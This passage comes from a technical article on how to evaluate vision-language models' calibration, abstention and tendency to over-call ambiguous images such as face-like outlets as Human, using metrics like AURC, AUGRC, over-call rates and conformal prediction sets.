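| Cartoon at 0.90 | Wrong | Overconfident by 0.50 | Right | Wrong |
| "Unknown" | Abstention | Abstention | Abstention | Right |

The distribution of votes keeps the most information, but estimating it precisely takes many votes. An estimate of a 60% share has a standard error of about 15 percentage points with ten votes and about 7 with 50.

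A set of acceptable answers is easier to collect than vote shares. Liu and colleagues built theirs from descriptions that people had already verified as true or false, and their split of entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts would also work for the outlet. Suppose Human and Cartoon are acceptable answers and Alien is not. A model that divides its probability evenly between Human and Cartoon has an aleatoric entropy of 0.69 nats and an epistemic entropy of zero. If it divides the probability between Human and Alien instead, the two values swap and total entropy stays the same. However, someone has to decide how many votes make an answer acceptable, and the set discards the vote shares, so a model that answers Human for every outlet gets a perfect score.

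"Unknown" is an appropriate answer for images where every offered answer is wrong. The May 2025 version of *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (Wang and Nalisnick, 2025) combined the precision and recall of rejection into an F1 score, their harmonic mean. This score should be compared with a baseline, because rejecting everything on the ECG test would give 0.50, more than Llama 3.2's 0.43. Treating "unknown" as the only right answer for the outlet image would penalize a model whose probabilities match the votes exactly, so it makes sense only if acting on either reading would be harmful.

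The direction of a model's bias is also harder to measure on disputed images. Suppose people's votes on each of 100 such outlets split 60% Human and 40% Cartoon, and a model gives each outlet the same probabilities. Because the model has to name one category, it answers Human 100 times instead of 60, although its probabilities are unbiased. On disputed images, evaluators should therefore compare the model's average probability of Human with the average share of Human votes. Counting excess Human answers works better on images that nearly everyone places in another category.

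### What each metric misses

Take ten answers ranked from most to least confident, with errors in third, eighth, ninth and tenth place. Any ranking metric summarizes this list.

AUROC for error detection is the share of pairs of one wrong and one right answer in which the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty. The 4 wrong and 6 right answers here form 24 pairs. The error in third place has higher uncertainty than two of the right answers, and the other three errors have higher uncertainty than all six, so AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a model with 40 errors in 1,000 answers and one with 400 can both have an AUROC of 0.83.

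The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) also reflects the number of errors. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives it as the mean of the selective risks at evenly spaced coverages, which estimates the risk for someone who picks a coverage at random. For the ten answers, selective risk is 0 after the first and second, 1/3 after the third, 1/4 after the fourth, and so on, ending at 4/10 after the tenth. The mean of these ten risks is 0.21.

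Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. Selective risk divides by the number of accepted answers, so an error near the top of the list dominates when few answers are accepted. They replace it with generalized risk:

generalized risk = (accepted wrong answers) / (all inputs)

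The AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, is the average of the generalized risk over the coverages. The next example moves the most confident error from third place to first.

| Place of the most confident error | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| First | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

AURC rises by 72% and AUGRC by 14%. In a benchmark of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, Traub and colleagues found that switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of methods on five. AURC's heavier penalty for confident over-calls is a weak reason to prefer it, because most of the extra penalty comes from coverages of 10% or 20%, which few systems would use. Neither metric shows whether the errors favour Human.

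AUROC (the area under the ROC curve) and AURC (the area under the risk-coverage curve) sometimes rank two models the same way. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that if two models are equally accurate, one has the better ROC curve at every point if and only if it has the better risk-coverage curve at every point. The metrics can disagree when the models differ in accuracy or their curves cross.

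The over-call rates, like risk, depend on the choice of denominator. Both count the non-Human inputs that the system labels Human without abstaining. The rate among accepted answers divides this count by the number of accepted non-Human inputs, while the rate over all inputs divides it by the total number of non-Human inputs. A system that accepts ten of 1,000 non-Human images and labels all ten Human has rates of 100% and 1%. Both are correct, but reporting only the 1% would make the system look safe even though it mislabels every non-Human image it accepts.

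| Metric | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for errors | How well the score ranks wrong answers above right ones | The number of errors and their direction |
| AURC | Average selective risk across all coverages | Direction, and the risk at the coverage a system will use |
| Calibration error | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Ranking, direction, and groups whose gaps offset each other |
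| Over-call rate among accepted answers | How often an accepted non-Human input gets the answer Human | How much the system declined, and bias towards other categories |
| Over-call rate over all inputs | How often any non-Human input ends in an accepted Human answer | Whether the rate is low only because the system rarely answers |
| Difference from control inputs | How much the over-call rate depends on what the control removed | The level of both rates, and anything the control left in place |

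### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, models A and B each classify 1,000 images that people read as non-human. At one entropy threshold, both accept the same 400 images, and their mean entropies are identical. Model A labels 20 of the 400 Human, and model B labels 320.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 40% | 40% |
| Over-call rate among accepted answers | 5% | 80% |
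| 95% interval | 3% to 8% | 76% to 84% |
| Over-call rate over all inputs | 2% | 32% |

Coverage and mean entropy do not show the difference, and selective risk might not either. If Model A assigned another 300 of the accepted images to the wrong non-human category, such as Animal for a cartoon, both models would have a selective risk of 80%.

Suppose the evaluator also gives the models blank images and applies the same threshold. Each model might label none of the accepted blanks Human, or all of them.

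| Model | Human on accepted images | Human on accepted blanks | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0% | +5 |
| A | 5% | 100% | −95 |
| B | 80% | 0% | +80 |
| B | 80% | 100% | −20 |

If Model B labels none of the blank images Human, its excess Human labels on other images depend on something in those images. If it labels all the blanks Human, that looks like its default answer, as it did for Qwen2-VL. Training on face-like objects might fix the first problem but would not obviously fix the second.

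The second row is also needed because Model A looks safe on the original test. If it labels every blank image Human, its 5% rate applies only to images with visible content, and a covered lens could set off an alarm all night.

A rate of 0% on blanks does not show that face-like patterns cause the over-calls, because any object might have the same effect. When given definitions, LLaVA called no colour patches Human but did call some background crops Human. The evaluator should also report how many blanks the threshold accepted. If Model B's entropy were high on every blank, the system would abstain on all of them, so its default answer would do no harm there.

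### The steps in order

1. Fix the answer set and the wording before seeing any results. Decide whether Human means a real person or anything that looks like one, and give annotators and models the same definition.

2. Record the raw probabilities before parsing the reply. Liu and colleagues could do this even with the closed model GPT-4o, because OpenAI supplies the probabilities of the 20 likeliest tokens. The total probability outside the answer list is worth keeping as well, since a model that puts most of its probability on an apology has not really chosen a category. Parsed answers need a rule for failures. Chen and colleagues' earlier parser counted any reply it could not read as Other. Their stricter one marks such replies as invalid, so they no longer look like correct rejections of Human. It made little difference in their check, where only one of 720 answers was unreadable, but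 it would matter for a model that often replies in sentences.

3. Rescale the scores on held-out data, and then leave the scale alone. For disputed images, the held-out labels should be votes. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) shows a complication with cross-validation, in which researchers split the data into parts, or folds, and test on each in turn. Each of its five folds had its own temperature, so equal confidences in two folds did not mean the same thing. The AURC of the pooled predictions could therefore differ appreciably from the average AURC of the folds, and the study reports the folds separately.

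4. Allow abstention. Run the test once without an "unknown" option and once with it, then apply the threshold to the answers that remain. An "unknown" reply lowers coverage just as a rejection by threshold does, so the reported coverage should include both. Models should also be compared at equal coverage, because one entropy threshold may accept 40% of images for one model and 90% for another.

5. Add controls, and give every model identical copies. Chen and colleagues derived each shuffled image from its file name, so the tiles landed in the same places for all models. Controls need checking as well. More than half the pixels in 40 of their 400 background crops were nearly white, although leaving these out changed no difference between regions and backgrounds by more than two points. Photographs of real people belong in the test too.

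6. Vary the wording, and report the results for each version. Between bare category names and definitions, LLaVA changed its answer on 51.5% of the non-Human regions and SmolVLM on 19.5%. An average over the wordings would hide this difference.

7. Report every rate by category and group, with an interval. Small groups produce wide ones. If a system accepts 20 images from a group and calls three of them Human, the over-call rate is 15%, but the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 36%. An evaluator who wants to compare groups may need to collect far more images from the rare ones than a random sample would contain.

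Steps 4 and 5 add the most work because each wording must be run with and without "unknown" on every image and every control. A developer who cannot do all these runs could test the extra wordings on a random subset.

### Limits on the errors in each class

The protocol measures over-calls after training. In *Classification with Abstention under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (September 2026) instead set a separate error limit for each of two classes and train a classifier to abstain as little as possible within those limits.

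Their method learns two overlapping regions. If the classes are Human and non-Human, one region should contain nearly all Human images and the other nearly all non-Human ones. An image that falls only in the Human region gets the answer Human, and an image in both regions gets no answer. With limits α₀ and α₁, the problem is to

minimize P(image in both regions), subject to P(image outside region j | class j) ≤ αⱼ for both classes.

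An ordinary confidence threshold sets no such limits.

Kalan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learned regions exceed each limit by at most a slack that shrinks roughly as 1/√nⱼ, where nⱼ is the number of training examples in class j. A class with 100 times fewer examples has about ten times as much slack. They also show that, in some problems, strict limits can force a non-random rule to abstain on everything, while a rule that just meets the limits would never abstain. They avoid this by randomizing. If the limit is 5% and the slack is another 5%, the rule keeps the learned region with probability one half and otherwise expands it to include every image. The expected error is then at most half of 10%, which meets the limit, but expanding the region increases abstention.

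The experiments covered medical measurements, telescope events, brain recordings, speech sounds, motor currents and artificial data, all with error limits of 5%. On the telescope data, the better version of the method abstained on 43% of cases, with errors of 4.2% and 4.9% in the two classes. An earlier method abstained on 60%. On other datasets, several average errors were slightly above the limit. Errors on the vertebral data, which has only 93 test patients, varied a lot between runs. The tests reported in the main text include no images, and the guarantee for the training algorithm covers only convex problems, whereas most of the experiments used neural networks.

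The limits apply to all inputs of a class, including those on which the system abstains. Suppose a system receives 1,000 non-Human images, abstains on 900, labels 50 correctly and labels the other 50 Human. It meets a 5% limit, but half of its accepted answers are over-calls. A limit for a whole class also doesn't cap the error rate for groups within it. If face-like objects make up 5% of the non-Human images, the system could label all of them Human and still meet the limit.

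Ambiguous images and shifts in the data weaken the guarantee further. Because the theory uses one recorded class per image, the guarantee limits errors against that label, no matter how people's votes were split. Like Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, it also assumes that training and future images come from the same distribution.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, state the usual guarantee as

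P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where X is an image, Y its label and C(X) the set. For α = 0.1, the set contains the label at least 90% of the time. Researchers call this share coverage, but it differs from the share of inputs on which a system answers, so "inclusion rate" is clearer here.

In a simple version, a developer takes 99 labelled images that the model did not train on and records the probability the model gives to each correct label. The 90th highest of these probabilities becomes the cutoff. If it is 0.15, the set for a new image contains every category with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives an image of an outlet 0.55 for Human, 0.30 for Cartoon and 0.05 for each other category, the set is {Human, Cartoon}. If it gives 0.90 for Human, the set is {Human}.

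The method's main attraction is that its guarantee does not require the model's probabilities to be calibrated, but the guarantee is only an average over images. Suppose a developer accepts an answer when the set has one member and abstains otherwise. If the sets for 1,000 images include the label 900 times, and 500 of the sets have one member, all 100 misses could be among those 500. The error rate on accepted answers would then be 20%, and every miss could be {Human}. A 90% inclusion rate therefore does not limit either selective risk or over-calls to 10%.

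On ambiguous images, the guarantee depends on how the developer chose the calibration labels. Stutz and colleagues point out that a single voted label ignores disagreement among experts, which is common for the skin conditions they study. For the outlet, {Human} always contains the majority label but contains a randomly chosen person's answer only 60% of the time. Their Monte Carlo method calibrates on labels drawn from the experts' votes, so the calibration accounts for how often the set contains a randomly chosen expert's answer.

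Later methods predict a credal set, or set of probability distributions. For the outlet, this might be every distribution with between 0.5 and 0.7 on Human and the rest on Cartoon. A narrow set around 0.6 would indicate that the image divides people, while a set from 0.1 to 0.9 would mean the model's estimate is too imprecise to show whether it does. Entropy alone does not separate these cases. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) describes how to calibrate these sets on images that each have a distribution of labels. The resulting sets contain the true distribution at the chosen rate if the distributions used for calibration are correct.

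A few dozen votes give only an estimate of the true distribution. According to *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024), the guarantee then covers the noisy estimates. It extends to the true distribution if the developer can bound the noise and enlarges the sets to allow for it. The paper suggests that the guarantee should hold in practice even without this adjustment, because noisy calibration data tend to make the sets larger, but it does not prove this.

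The basic guarantee also depends on calibration and new images coming from the same distribution. If a developer calibrates on clear portraits and animals, the model may give nearly every correct label a high probability, so the cutoff would be high. A model that gives Human a probability of 0.95 for face-like objects, such as outlets, would then return {Human} for them, and the inclusion rate would be far below 90%. Calibrating on a separate sample of face-like objects would restore the guarantee for such objects.
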